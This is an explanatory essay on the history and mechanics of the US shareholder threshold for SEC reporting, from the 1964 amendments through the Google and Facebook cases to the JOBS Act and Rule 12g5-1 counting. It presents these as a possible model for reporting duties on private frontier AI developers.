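# The JOBS Act shareholder threshold as a precedent for reporting duties on privately funded AI developers

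## How US law decides which companies must publish their accounts

A company in the United States can grow very large without publishing its accounts. Federal securities law requires publication only when a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, sells shares to the general public, or passes a certain size, measured by its assets and number of registered shareholders. Congress added the size rule in 1964 as Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The shareholder threshold was 500 for almost fifty years, until the JOBS Act of 2012 raised it to 2,000. Legislators who now want regular reports from companies that build advanced AI face a problem much like the one Congress faced in 1964. They have to decide what to measure, such as shareholders, revenue, or the computing power that goes into a model, and at what level the duty should begin.

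A share is a part-ownership of a company. In a private company, a limited group of people holds the shares, usually the founders, some employees, and investors such as venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies hoping to sell them later at a profit. Outsiders cannot easily buy shares, and the company does not have to disclose its revenue or debts to the general public. In everyday speech, a public company is one whose shares anyone can buy through a broker, because they trade on an exchange such as the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Lawyers often use the term more broadly, for any company that must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. "Reporting company" is the clearer name for this wider group. Most reporting companies are also listed on an exchange, but Section 12(g) can force a company to report without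 requiring it to list.

### Three ways into public reporting

The oldest rule applies to companies with shares on a national exchange, which since 1934 have had to register those shares with the SEC and keep the information up to date.

The second route is a registered sale of shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that offers shares to the public must first file a registration statement, and since 1936 most companies that have made such an offering have had to file regular reports afterwards, whether or not their shares are listed on an exchange. Start-ups avoid this route by selling their shares privately. The 1933 Act exempts sales that do not involve a "public offering", a phrase it leaves undefined, and in 1953 the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers buyers who can "fend for themselves". Today companies mostly identify such buyers using the SEC's category of accredited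 investors, whom the rules treat as able to do without public disclosure, chiefly because of their wealth or income. *“Publicness” in Contemporary Securities Regulation After the JOBS Act* (Langevoort and Thompson, 2013) gives as examples institutions and people with an income above $200,000 a year or a net worth of more than $1 million. A company can raise billions of dollars from accredited investors without making a public offering.

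A company chooses whether to list its shares or sell them to the public, but it can also become subject to reporting duties because of its size. Langevoort and Thompson regard this as the real change that Congress made in 1964, since the duties could now apply to a company that had taken no step towards the public markets. The size test requires a company to have both more than $10 million in assets and enough "holders of record" of a single class of its shares (since 2012, 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors).

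The shareholder threshold counts "holders of record", the people or entities named as owners in the company's share register. The register may not name the beneficial owner, who has the economic interest in the share. Most people who buy shares through a broker never appear in a register, because the broker's firm or its nominee holds the shares for them in "street name". *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* (Alon-Beck and Livingstone, 2023) gives the example of 200 investors who buy through one brokerage firm and add only one holder to the count. An entity that pools several investors' money in a single holding also usually counts as one holder.

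### What a reporting company has to file

Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement on Form S-1. The statement describes the company's business, finances, risks, managers and plans for the money raised, and buyers receive most of it as the prospectus. A company that has to register because of its size, rather than because it is selling shares, files a similar document, Form 10.

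After that, the company files periodic reports, mainly the annual report, Form 10-K. The *Special Study of Securities Markets* (SEC, 1963) lists what the form already contained at the time: a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement certified by an independent accountant, the directors' names, shareholdings and pay, the principal shareholders, and any interest the company's officers had in its important transactions. The modern form is much longer and adds, among other things, a discussion of risks and management's explanation of the results. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is shorter and unaudited. Form 8-K reports events that investors should hear about before the next regular report, such as a change of control or a large acquisition.

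All of these documents are public, so competitors, journalists, trade unions and government departments can read them as easily as shareholders can. Under Section 18 of the 1934 Act, a person who makes a materially false or misleading statement in a filing is liable to anyone who traded in reliance on it at a price that it affected (Ferrell, 2003, *Mandated Disclosure and Stock Returns*). Buyers can also sue over a false S-1. The law against securities fraud applies to private companies too, but they can mostly stay silent, while a reporting company must disclose information on set subjects at set times.

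### The over-the-counter market and the Special Study

The 1934 Act left out a large part of the stock market. Many companies' shares traded "over the counter", meaning that dealers in different places bought and sold them directly and quoted prices to one another. An SEC report of 1936 called these markets "one of the enigmas of our financial system". Congress wrote rules for the exchanges, which it could see, and left the rest to the SEC. The SEC moved slowly, according to Langevoort and Thompson, partly because it feared that a hostile Supreme Court would cut back its powers. For three decades, even a big company with many shareholders could avoid reporting as long as it did not list its shares on an exchange or make a registered sale of them.

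The gap grew with the market. By Ferrell's figures, over-the-counter share sales rose from $2.1 billion in 1935 to $38.9 billion in 1961, or from 16 percent to 61 percent of sales on the exchanges. Bills to close the gap failed. A 1952 bill would have covered companies with as few as ten shareholders and $500,000 in assets. Another, with thresholds of 750 shareholders and $2 million, cleared a Senate committee in 1957 but went no further. The principle had wide support, and the SEC blamed the failures mainly on disputes about where to set the threshold and how the insider-trading rules would affect dealers who sat on companies' boards.

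In 1961 Congress ordered a general inquiry into the securities markets, and the resulting Special Study was sent to Congress in instalments in 1963. Its staff took every fifth name from a national list of 13,335 companies in whose shares dealers had shown an interest, dropped the listed and foreign companies, and sent a questionnaire to the remaining 1,965. They received 1,618 substantially complete answers. They also asked half of the companies for any financial reports they had sent to shareholders in 1961. Excluding banks and insurers, more than a quarter of those that responded had sent none. Among the companies that did report, 23 percent had sent accounts without an auditor's certificate, and a third had left out the explanatory notes, which cover matters such as long-term contracts and contingent liabilities.

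The Special Study's best-known figure concerns fraud. Its staff reviewed every fraud case that the SEC had announced over eighteen months and found 107 proceedings that named a particular security. In 99 of them, or 93 percent, the company had no duty to file regular reports. But the SEC estimated that about 86 percent of the over-the-counter companies that dealers quoted did not report either, so non-reporting companies would have supplied most of the over-the-counter cases even if they were no more prone to fraud than the others. In the Special Study's opening part, the SEC itself described the whole as "not a picture of pervasive fraudulent activity". The survey of what shareholders received is better evidence for the reform.

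### Why Congress counted shareholders

Since the principle was no longer in much dispute, the Special Study put most of its effort into the trigger. In theory, the SEC reasoned, every company with outside investors ought to report. In practice the agency could not handle that many filings, and small companies would bear a cost out of proportion to the public interest in them. The staff therefore looked for a measure that was easy to enforce and that would pick out the companies that mattered. They collected data on five:

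- the number of shareholders of record
- total assets
- how often shares changed hands on the company's register in a year
- how much of the stock the ten largest holders owned
- how many dealers quoted a price

The number of shareholders proved the best measure. The SEC thought it "the most direct and simple criterion of public-investor interest", and companies with more shareholders also tended to have more trading in their shares. In 1961, 95.5 percent of companies with fewer than 25 holders recorded fewer than 25 share transfers, while 68.1 percent of those with 5,000 or more holders recorded at least 2,000. In each band from 300 holders upwards, a majority of companies had at least 100 transfers. Assets showed no clear relation to the number of shareholders except among the very largest companies.

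The SEC would have preferred, at least in theory, to measure trading itself. It could not think of a workable direct test, so it settled for the shareholder count as "at least a rough, indirect measure of activity". That description supported using the count, but it also shows that the count was partly a proxy for trading. Its value depended on a correlation between the two in the 1961 data, and nothing in the law would keep that correlation in place.

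The level of the threshold was mostly a matter of workload. The staff estimated how many companies each possible line would bring in, including an allowance of 25 percent for companies that their list had missed:

| Shareholders of record | Companies covered | Already filing reports | New to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | 6,910 | 1,438 | 5,472 |
| 500 or more | 5,301 | 1,328 | 3,973 |
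| 750 or more | 4,070 | 1,210 | 2,860 |
| 1,000 or more | 3,184 | 1,011 | 2,173 |
| 2,000 or more | 1,815 | 619 | 1,196 |

The SEC judged that any company with 300 holders was public by any sensible definition, but that it could not take on 5,472 new filers at once. It proposed a threshold of 750 holders at first, 500 after about two years, and 300 permanently two years after that. It opposed an asset test, arguing that investors in small companies deserve as much protection as investors in large ones and often need it more. In a footnote, it assumed that the new law, or the rules under it, would define shareholders to include "known beneficial holders". In 40 percent of the companies the SEC's staff surveyed, brokers and bank nominees held between 10 and 29 percent of the shares, and the staff could not tell how many people they held them for.

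Congress followed part of this advice. The Securities Acts Amendments, which became law on August 20, 1964, set the threshold at 750 holders and later lowered it to 500, but no lower. They added an asset test of $1 million after all. By the Special Study's estimates, a test of that size would exclude about 17 percent of the companies with 500 or more shareholders. The Amendments also counted only holders "of record", which left out investors whose shares were held in a broker's name. Langevoort and Thompson, following the historian Joel Seligman, describe the outcome as a compromise between the regulators and the securities industry that spared some 1,600 companies earlier SEC proposals would have covered.

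The SEC raised the test's asset threshold by stages to $10 million, but the holder threshold stayed at 500 until 2012. As Alon-Beck and Livingstone remark, $10 million is a trivial sum for a company with serious venture capital, so the holder count became the only part of the test that mattered for such companies. Over the same period, the count became a poorer measure of how widely a company's shares were owned. Trading volume grew so fast in the late 1960s that brokers could not keep up with the paperwork of transferring certificates, and street-name holding spread as the remedy. A company could then add thousands of beneficial owners while adding hardly any holders of record.

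### What the 1964 law did for investors

The 1964 amendments gave economists an unusually good way to test whether compulsory reporting benefits investors. Earlier research had compared share prices before and after the original laws of 1933 and 1934, but could not separate the laws' effects from those of the Great Depression. The 1964 duties applied only to over-the-counter companies, so listed companies, which had been subject to the same rules for thirty years, could serve as a control group.

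In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) found that shares of the companies most affected by the law earned about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From when the amendments were first proposed to when they took effect, the estimated gain was 11.5 to 22.1 percent relative to similar listed companies. The estimate for the shorter period is easier to trust because less else can happen in a few weeks, while the estimate for the longer period varies widely with the choice of comparison. In a shorter version of the paper for the magazine *Regulation*, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits, as measured by stock returns, substantially outweighed the cost of complying.

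Ferrell looked mainly at volatility, meaning how widely a share's returns swing. Standard databases did not cover over-the-counter shares from those years, so he built his own, covering the three years on either side of January 1965. He used it to compare over-the-counter companies with listed ones. He found that the volatility of over-the-counter shares fell substantially relative to the listed market once reporting began, and that the two markets behaved much more alike afterwards. A measure of how closely individual shares move together did not change. He also found that prices rose as investors came to expect the law.

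The value of a fall in volatility is debatable. George Stigler found in 1964 that returns on new share issues varied about half as much after the 1933 Act as before it, but still concluded that the Act had done investors no good. Ferrell reads the evidence differently. In a summary of the published version of his paper, he cites theoretical work predicting that better disclosure will reduce volatility specific to a single company. The rise in prices is harder to dismiss, although it may be partly a transfer. If reporting makes it harder for insiders to enrich themselves at the company's expense, outside shareholders gain what the insiders lose, and the economy as a whole may gain much less.

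Neither study can isolate the effect of published accounts, because the 1964 law introduced regular reports together with rules on what shareholders must learn before they vote and limits on trading by insiders. The sample also consists only of companies that stayed and complied, which not all companies do. In 1999 a similar duty began to apply to companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic quotation system for small stocks. Ferrell cites work by Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz, who found that the affected companies' shares became easier to trade, but that most companies on the board moved to other markets rather than comply.

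All of this evidence concerns shareholders, but regulators have their own reasons to want the reports. A frontier AI developer trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. While it raises its money privately and stays under the shareholder limit, officials have no 10-K showing its revenue, its spending on computing or the suppliers it depends on. Alon-Beck and Livingstone quote a 2022 complaint about unicorns (private companies worth a billion dollars or more) by Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, that regulators had "absolutely no visibility". Her complaint also fits such a developer well.

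## Google and Facebook under the 500-shareholder rule

Google and Facebook are the best-known companies to reach the old limit of 500 holders while private. Neither depended on the stock market for money, and both paid staff partly in shares or promises of shares. People often cite them as proof that Section 12(g) pushed large technology companies into an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

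### Google, 2002 to 2004

Google had a commercial reason to keep its accounts private, since it thought that publishing them in detail would help its competitors, according to the SEC's *Google, Inc. and David C. Drummond* (2005), an order that settled a later case. Its chief competitors were already public.

Google also gave its staff stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Under a separate SEC rule, a private company that granted more than $5 million of options in twelve months had to give the recipients detailed financial statements. In September 2002 Google saw that it was nearing that limit and stopped granting options, partly because it feared the statements would leak. It resumed in February 2003, after its general counsel wrongly concluded that other exemptions would cover the grants. Google issued about $49 million of options in 2003 and another $33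 million in the first four months of 2004 without providing the required statements. It settled with the SEC in January 2005 without admitting or denying the findings.

Outsiders could not see the value of Google's option grants, but they could reasonably guess how many holders it had. Battelle Media's *Google Filing Watch* (2004) cited a 2003 report in the financial weekly *Barron's* that Google appeared to have more than 500 holders, a count that then included people with options. Bazeley (2004), in *Rule may compel Google to open books*, cited as evidence Google's more than 1,000 employees and its recruitment page, which advertised "pre-IPO stock options".

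Section 12(g) applies to the number of holders on the last day of a company's fiscal year, so the exact day on which Google passed 500 had no legal effect. Google's fiscal year ended on December 31, 2003, and it then had 120 days to register. Because 2004 was a leap year, the 120th day was April 29, not April 30 as several reports stated. Google filed on April 29, which Tech Monitor (2004) called the last possible date.

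Most of the holders were probably staff. Because Google had not registered its option grants properly, it later had to offer to buy back the options and the shares that people had acquired with them. According to Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), filed for that offer in August, 1,105 current and former employees and consultants held such shares. Some of them may have acquired their shares after December, but the total is more than twice the limit. Congress had adopted the shareholder count in 1964 partly as a rough measure of trading, but Google exceeded the limit while its shares had no public market.

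As the deadline approached, Google could publish reports without listing its shares on an exchange, as the jeans maker Levi Strauss did. Scott Spector, a lawyer at the firm Fenwick & West, told Bazeley that reporting without listing brought "all the disadvantages of being a public company and none of the advantages". A company that did this could also lose control over trading in its shares, since in some circumstances holders could start selling them over the counter. According to Bazeley, Google could instead give the same information only to shareholders, an option the SEC had set out in 2001. A few companies had done so, at the risk of leaks. Google could also buy back shares, though few experts expected it to.

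Google chose to list, and on April 29 it filed its *Form S-1* (2004), proposing to sell up to $2.7 billion of shares. The Register (2004) called the filing "the world's first look at the company's financials". Google had been profitable since 2001 and held $455 million in cash and short-term investments. Its revenue nearly tripled in 2003, but its profit barely grew, mainly because of share-based pay and a much larger tax bill.

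| Period | Revenue as filed in April 2004 | Revenue as restated by August 2004 | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $86.4 million | $86.4 million | $7.0 million |
| 2002 | $347.8 million | $439.5 million | $99.7 million |
| 2003 | $961.9 million | $1,465.9 million | $105.6 million |
| January to March 2004 | $389.6 million | $651.6 million | $64.0 million |

The two revenue columns differ because Google changed how it counted advertising on other companies' websites. In April it left out the share of advertisers' fees that it passed on to those websites. By August it was counting the whole fee, as its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2004) explains. Profit stayed the same, but revenue for 2003 rose by about half. Legislators who set a revenue threshold for a duty would have to specify which method applies.

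On April 29, Google also filed the Form 10 that Section 12(g) requires, and it took effect on June 28. From then on, Google was a reporting company without a listing. Its co-founder Larry Page (2004) used *Form 3* to disclose his shareholding the same day, as the law requires of a reporting company's directors and officers. The company filed its first quarterly report on August 16, and its IPO registration did not take effect until August 19. Google had therefore spent more than seven weeks in the position that Spector thought no company would want.

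### Facebook and restricted stock units

Facebook reached the limit later because it changed how it paid its employees and because SEC staff agreed not to object. In December 2007 the SEC had exempted employee stock options from Section 12(g), on certain conditions. The exemption did not cover restricted stock units, according to *SEC Exempts Restricted Stock Units From Exchange Act Registration*, a note on the later changes by the law firm Hinshaw. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met, such as a period of service. The employee pays nothing for it and owns no share until then. Facebook switched from options to these units to avoid the shareholder limit, according to *Could SEC Rule 144 Screw Facebook’s Rank and File?* by the accounting firm Withum.

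The units might themselves legally count as a class of shares, with every employee who held one counted as a holder. By October 2008 Facebook had nearly 1,000 employees and was close to 500 shareholders, according to Adweek's *Facebook Gets SEC Disclosure Exemption as Number of Stockholders Grows*. On October 13 its lawyers, from the same firm as Spector, asked the SEC's staff to treat the units differently. The staff replied the next day in the SEC's *Facebook, Inc* (2008), a letter of a few sentences, and agreed not to object if Facebook left the units unregistered. They gave no opinion on the legal question, and the relief would end if Facebook had to register any other class of securities or if control of the company changed.

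The relief covered only restricted stock units. People who owned Facebook shares still counted toward the 500-shareholder threshold, and their number could grow whenever an early employee sold to several buyers. SEC staff gave similar letters to Twitter and the games company Zynga in 2011, and extended the relief to private companies generally on February 13, 2012. *SEC No-Action Letter on RSUs in Private Companies* (2012), a note from the National Center for Employee Ownership, explains that the units represent only potential shares, so their holders are not yet shareholders.

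By the end of 2011 Facebook had about 379 million restricted stock units outstanding. Employees granted units before 2011 would receive their shares only after an IPO or a sale of the company. This kept thousands of people off the share register and helped Facebook delay public reporting, but it also gave those employees a strong reason to press for a listing.

### The Goldman Sachs vehicle

In January 2011, newspapers reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the Russian firm Digital Sky Technologies had invested $500 million in Facebook at a valuation of about $50 billion. Goldman also planned to raise up to $1.5 billion from wealthy clients through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which would pool their money and hold the Facebook shares in its own name. The reported minimum investment was $2 million, so as many as 750 clients could have taken part. That many would have exceeded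 the 500-shareholder limit on their own, but the SPV would have been the only new holder on Facebook's register.

Pooling investors in this way is common and usually lawful. However, an SEC rule against evasion requires a company to count the people behind a registered holder if it knows, or has reason to know, that the arrangement serves primarily to get around Section 12(g). Whether Facebook had to count the investors in Goldman's vehicle therefore depended on the vehicle's main purpose. Critics thought it was obviously a way to raise money from hundreds of people without publishing accounts. But there were also business reasons for it, since it earned Goldman fees and would have given Facebook one shareholder to deal with instead of hundreds. A court could have found that the main purpose was either to avoid disclosure or to gain these business benefits.

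In late December 2010, newspapers reported that the SEC had requested information from firms involved in selling shares of Facebook and other private internet companies. After the Goldman deal became known, the press reported that the agency was also reviewing its disclosure rules for private companies. The SEC never brought a case over the vehicle, so the deal did not settle how the rule against evasion applies to such an investment.

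On January 17 Goldman withdrew the offer from its clients in the United States. It said the decision was its own and cited the rules on private offerings, not the shareholder limit. Those rules then barred companies from advertising a private sale of shares to US investors, and Goldman said the intense press coverage might be inconsistent with them. Foreign clients invested $1 billion. The withdrawal did not affect Facebook's shareholder count, because a vehicle for foreign clients is also one holder of record.

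When Facebook announced the completed deal on January 21, it said that even before Goldman invested, it had expected to pass 500 shareholders during 2011 and would therefore begin publishing financial reports by April 30, 2012. This weakens the charge that the vehicle was meant to keep Facebook's accounts private permanently. Even if Facebook had added 500 shareholders that year, the deadline would have been the same.

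Facebook filed its S-1 on February 1, 2012, almost three months before that date. It had earned $1 billion in 2011 on revenue of $3.7 billion. In a letter to investors, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company was going public for its employees and existing investors, whom it had promised shares they could one day sell.

### Whether the rule forced the two companies to list

Section 12(g) set a date for publishing accounts but did not require a listing, and Google spent seven weeks as an unlisted reporting company. Carta, a firm that keeps share registers for private companies, repeats the usual view in *Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act* (2023), a brief against any tightening of the rule. It writes that the section "essentially forced Google and Facebook to go public", which is wrong if taken literally.

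The word "essentially" makes the claim more reasonable. Secrecy is much of the appeal of staying private, and a company that has to publish its accounts loses it. The company bears most of the burdens of being public whether or not it lists, and listing would also bring it new money and a market for its shares. Sjostrom (2011), in *Questioning the 500 Equity Holders Trigger*, objects to the old limit on the same ground as Spector. The lawyers Bazeley interviewed said companies nearing the limit usually listed before they reached it.

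In the letter that opens the April S-1, Google's founders wrote of the rule, "The deadline imposed by this requirement accelerated our decision." They had long thought that Google would probably go public one day, but the company was making money, its investors were patient, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had made public companies' duties heavier. In favor of listing, they cited the deadline, the declining value of secrecy as Google grew, and the wish of employees and early investors to be able to sell, which Google called a significant factor. The founders had an interest in presenting the IPO as their own choice, but the SEC's later findings support their account of how much the company valued its secrecy. Without the rule, Google would probably still have listed, perhaps a year or more later, and the public would have waited longer to see its accounts.

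The evidence is weaker for Facebook. It had known its deadline for more than a year, and its employees were waiting for shares that only an IPO or a sale could deliver. The JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000 on April 5, 2012, before the deadline arrived, and Facebook still listed on May 18. Its accounts had already been public for two months when the limit rose, and preparations for the sale were far advanced, so this is an imperfect test of the rule's effect. But it suggests that the desire to sell shares had become at least as strong a reason to list as the law.

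Few other companies were in the same position. *The Once and Future Irrelevancy of Section 12(g)* (2015), by law professor Usha Rodrigues, examined companies that went public between 2000 and the JOBS Act. Fewer than 3 percent of them had more than 400 shareholders, as Alon-Beck and Livingstone report. They add that nothing indicates that most of these companies listed solely because of the limit. The figure undercuts the argument, common in Congress before the JOBS Act, that the threshold was a general burden on growing companies.

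The count is less informative about companies that changed their behaviour to stay below 400. A company that rationed its shares, bought some back, or paid its staff in restricted stock units would appear in the other 97 percent if it later listed, and a company that sold itself to a competitor would not appear at all. The count also gives every company equal weight, although Google is one of the few near or over the limit. It excludes Facebook, which listed a few weeks after the period ended. The rule could therefore affect very few companies and still determine when the public first saw the accounts of one of the most important companies of its time.

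## The JOBS Act of 2012 and how shareholders are counted since

Facebook's difficulty with the 500-holder limit soon reached Congress. In March 2011 Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the head of the SEC demanding that the agency justify its rules on raising capital, particularly the shareholder limit. Langevoort and Thompson consider the letter pivotal. Members of Congress found that other technology companies shared Facebook's complaint, and a little over a year after the letter, Congress quadrupled the limit.

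### Who wanted a higher limit

Technology companies reached the shareholder limit because they paid their staff in shares. The SEC staff's relief for restricted stock units helped only until the units turned into shares.

The 500-holder limit caused a different problem for community banks. They often sell shares to customers and neighbours, who appear on the register in their own names, so a bank could pass the limit while it was still a small business. Reports to the SEC then came on top of the financial reports it already filed with banking regulators. The SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* (2016), which later wrote the new thresholds into the agency's rules, mentions a trade association's estimate that regular reporting costs $650,000 a year. This expense mattered far more to a small bank than to Facebook.

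Old family firms could pass 500 shareholders without selling a share, because each inheritance split a holding among more heirs. The banks and family firms had a fair argument, since Congress had counted shareholders in 1964 partly as a rough measure of trading, and heirs and small-town investors may hardly trade.

The higher limit became part of the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act, a larger package that its supporters presented as a way to create jobs. That was a strong selling point in an election year, and the White House backed the bill. The SEC never supported the legislation and, according to Langevoort and Thompson, apparently opposed much of it.

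### The new thresholds

President Obama signed the act on April 5, 2012, and the new thresholds applied at once. Section 501 of the act (*112th Congress Public Law 106*; U.S. Congress, 2012) requires a company to register if it ends its fiscal year with assets above $10 million and a single class of shares that has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors. The company still has 120 days to register. The asset figure changed nothing in practice because the SEC already applied it by rule. A company can therefore have up to 1,999 holders in a class without reporting, as long as no more than 499 of them are non-accredited.

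A company near the limit now has to know how wealthy its shareholders are. Someone who was an accredited investor when they bought their shares may not be one ten years later. The SEC requires a company to judge each holder's status as of the last day of its fiscal year and to have a reasonable belief that the holder still qualifies. Several commenters wanted companies to be allowed to rely on what buyers told them when they bought their shares, but the SEC refused because that information could be "years or decades old".

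Excluding employees from the count probably mattered more to technology companies than raising the threshold. Section 502 excludes anyone who received shares under an employee compensation plan in a transaction exempt from registration. The SEC interpreted this broadly in its 2016 rule, which lets a company leave out directors, officers and many individual consultants as well as ordinary employees. The company can also leave out people who received their shares while they worked there and have since left, and people whose plan shares became shares in another company through a merger. It need only reasonably believe, when it issues the shares, that the exemption applies. Most of the 1,105 current and former staff and consultants who held Google shares in 2004 would probably not count today, although this could be disputed because Google made mistakes about its exemptions.

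Nichols warns, in a guide for the law firm Cooley last reviewed in December 2025, that someone who buys plan shares from an employee will probably count toward the shareholder threshold, even though the employee did not.

Congress also told the SEC to exempt shares sold through crowdfunding, in which a company raises small sums from many people online, from the shareholder count. It let the SEC attach conditions, and the SEC requires the company to be up to date with its annual crowdfunding reports, have no more than $25 million in assets, and use a registered transfer agent, a firm that keeps share registers. A similar conditional exemption covers the larger of the two kinds of small public offering under Regulation A, which has its own lighter reporting duties.

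Banks and bank holding companies must register at 2,000 holders of record, regardless of how many are accredited. Congress extended this rule to savings and loan holding companies in December 2015.

The number of shareholders at which a company may stop reporting is much lower than the number at which it must start. A company that reports only because of its size can normally stop when a class of its shares has fewer than 300 holders of record, or fewer than 500 if its assets have stayed at or below $10 million for three years. Congress did not change those figures in 2012, except to let banks stop at fewer than 1,200 holders. The employee exclusion applies only when a company works out whether it must start reporting, so it has to count its staff when it wants to stop.

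### Four attempts to count beneficial owners

Much of the opposition concerned how the law counted shareholders. In March 2012 Luis Aguilar, a Democratic member of the SEC, warned that the count left out a "potentially unlimited number of beneficial owners" whose shares were held in the names of banks and brokers. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, spoke of companies hiding thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of investors. If one name on the register could represent hundreds of people, a company that managed its register carefully might never reach the limit of 2,000 names.

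Democrats tried four times to deal with this in the bill. *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* (Platt, 2022) traces the attempts through the congressional record to support its argument, which others dispute, that the SEC cannot make the change alone. Representative Mike Capuano made the first attempt in October 2011, when the House Financial Services Committee was working on the bill. His amendment would have counted beneficial holders instead of holders of record, and it specifically included the investors in SPVs. The committee's chairman asked him whether the law treated a single SPV as one investor, and Capuano replied, "That's what I'm trying to change." A Republican member objected that the decision belonged to the SEC, and Barney Frank, the senior Democrat, suggested a clause that would only confirm the SEC's power to make it. Capuano withdrew his amendment before the session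 ended.

Capuano offered a milder version when the bill reached the House floor in March 2012. It would have required the SEC to study whether to count beneficial owners, and to make the change if the study found it necessary and appropriate. David Schweikert, a Republican, proposed a narrower study of whether the SEC needed new tools to enforce its existing rule against evasion. Schweikert agreed in the debate that the SEC could already act without Congress, but he wanted the SEC to bring the issue back to Congress if it saw a problem. The House adopted Schweikert's proposal and rejected Capuano's.

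Senate Democrats then proposed a substitute for the House bill and, after the Senate rejected it, an amendment. Both would have required the SEC to include beneficial owners in the count. Senator Jack Reed argued that under the House bill many companies with a large number of beneficial shareholders could "remain dark". The amendment also failed.

A senator could have voted against the substitute for reasons unrelated to counting shareholders, so that vote alone is weak evidence on the issue. But Congress knew about the gap, because witnesses from the SEC, universities and the securities industry had explained how share ownership had changed since 1964. Congress still raised the threshold without changing what it measured. Langevoort and Thompson predicted that the result would be "a de facto repeal of section 12(g)".

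### How a company counts under Rule 12g5-1

The method of counting is in Rule 12g5-1, a short SEC regulation that dates from January 1965. The current text is in the eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A company starts with its share register and counts each person or entity that appears there as an owner. If it has kept the register badly, it adds the owners that a proper register would have shown. It then applies several rules about who counts as one holder:

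- A corporation, partnership, trust or other organization is one holder.
- Trustees or custodians who act for a single trust, estate or account are one holder.
- Co-owners of the same shares are one holder.
- Very similar names that seem to belong to the same person may be one holder.
- Each unregistered certificate is a separate holder, unless the company can show that fewer people own them.

Next, the company subtracts the employees and the crowdfunding and Regulation A investors whom it may exclude. Finally, it checks whether any remaining name represents other people whom it must count instead. If it knows that shares are in a voting trust or a similar arrangement, it must count the people who hold the trust's certificates. It must also count the people behind any arrangement that exists mainly to avoid the reporting rules.

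Large depositories are counted by account, as the accounting firm PwC explains in *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* Cede & Co., for example, is the registered owner of most exchange-traded shares in the United States, and each account it holds shares for counts as a separate holder. Those accounts mostly belong to banks and brokers, so the count still leaves out their customers.

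A company generally counts an SPV as one holder, because an SPV is an organization and, under the rule, shares that an organization holds "shall be included as so held by one person". The only exception in that sentence is for vehicles that pool crowdfunding investors. For these, the company may leave out the individuals but must count any investors that are not individuals. Some commentators write that a company must always count the people behind an SPV, but the SEC would not have needed this exception if companies already had to count the investors behind every SPV.

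A company must count the beneficial owners of an SPV, rather than the SPV as one holder, if it "knows or has reason to know" that the form of holding is "used primarily to circumvent" the reporting provisions. The word "primarily" makes this test hard to meet, and organizers can usually point to some other reason for an SPV, as Goldman could with its Facebook vehicle. Alon-Beck and Livingstone give the example of limiting liability, since a failed investment then harms the SPV but not the fund behind it. If that is the main purpose, the SPV still counts as one holder, even if the lower count also helps the company.

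An SPV can also weaken the limit on non-accredited investors. An SPV set up to buy one company's shares is generally accredited only if all its owners are. Otherwise, it counts as one of the 499 non-accredited holders allowed, even if several of its owners are non-accredited.

A company can also lower the count without any vehicle, because the limits apply to each class of shares separately. Start-ups usually give common stock to founders and employees and sell preferred stock, which has extra rights, to investors. A company with 1,900 accredited holders of common stock and another 1,900 of preferred has 3,800 shareholders and no duty to report. Alon-Beck and Livingstone think that a company could stay below the thresholds indefinitely by creating new classes. However, shares of substantially similar character, with substantially similar rights, count as one class under the statute. Nichols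 also points out that if all the preferred stock converts into common stock, the company has to count the combined group.

### The staff study of October 2012

Schweikert's proposal for a study became Section 504 of the act, and the SEC's staff released their report on October 15, 2012. They found that the SEC and private litigants had rarely used the clause on circumvention, so there was little precedent on what it means. They nevertheless concluded that the SEC's existing powers were adequate. Evasion was hard to detect at the outset, but once something alerted them, the staff could investigate it like any other suspected violation.

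According to *JOBS Act Section 504 Report on Authority to Enforce Exchange Act Rule 12g5-1* (2012), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, SEC staff thought the higher shareholder limit might give companies less reason to evade it, although the separate limit on non-accredited investors might offset this. The staff said it was too early to judge and recommended no legislation.

The staff's conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public cannot inspect a private company's share register, so the SEC will often depend on a tip or a newspaper story to learn that an SPV exists. Even then, it has to show the vehicle's main purpose. The staff were probably right that a higher limit would reduce evasion, but it does so partly by allowing what companies could previously do only by evading the rule. The staff also did not say whether the SEC had the power to redefine holders of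 record as beneficial owners.

The report estimated that about 87 percent of the companies then reporting because of Section 12(g) would not have had to start under the new thresholds, according to a Widener Law commentary. The SEC's 1963 estimates had suggested a somewhat smaller effect, with a threshold of 2,000 holders bringing in about 70 percent fewer new companies than one of 500. The 87 percent did not all stop reporting in 2012, since most still had to fall below 300 holders first, so the figure is a better guide to how many similar companies would never have to start. The staff also cited research suggesting that staying private has some benefits, including that private companies avoid revealing information to competitors and invest with a longer view than public ones.

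### A worked count

Suppose a company has well over $10 million in assets and one class of shares. Its register lists 1,200 accredited investors, 300 investors who are not accredited, 3,000 employees who received shares under a compensation plan, and one SPV. The SPV has 900 investors, all accredited, and a genuine business purpose. The last column shows the result if the company had to count the SPV's investors individually and the law were otherwise unchanged.

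| | Before the JOBS Act | Current rule | Current rule with look-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited investors | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Non-accredited investors | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Employees with plan shares | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The SPV | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| **Total** | **4,501** | **1,501** | **2,400** |
| Threshold for all holders | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
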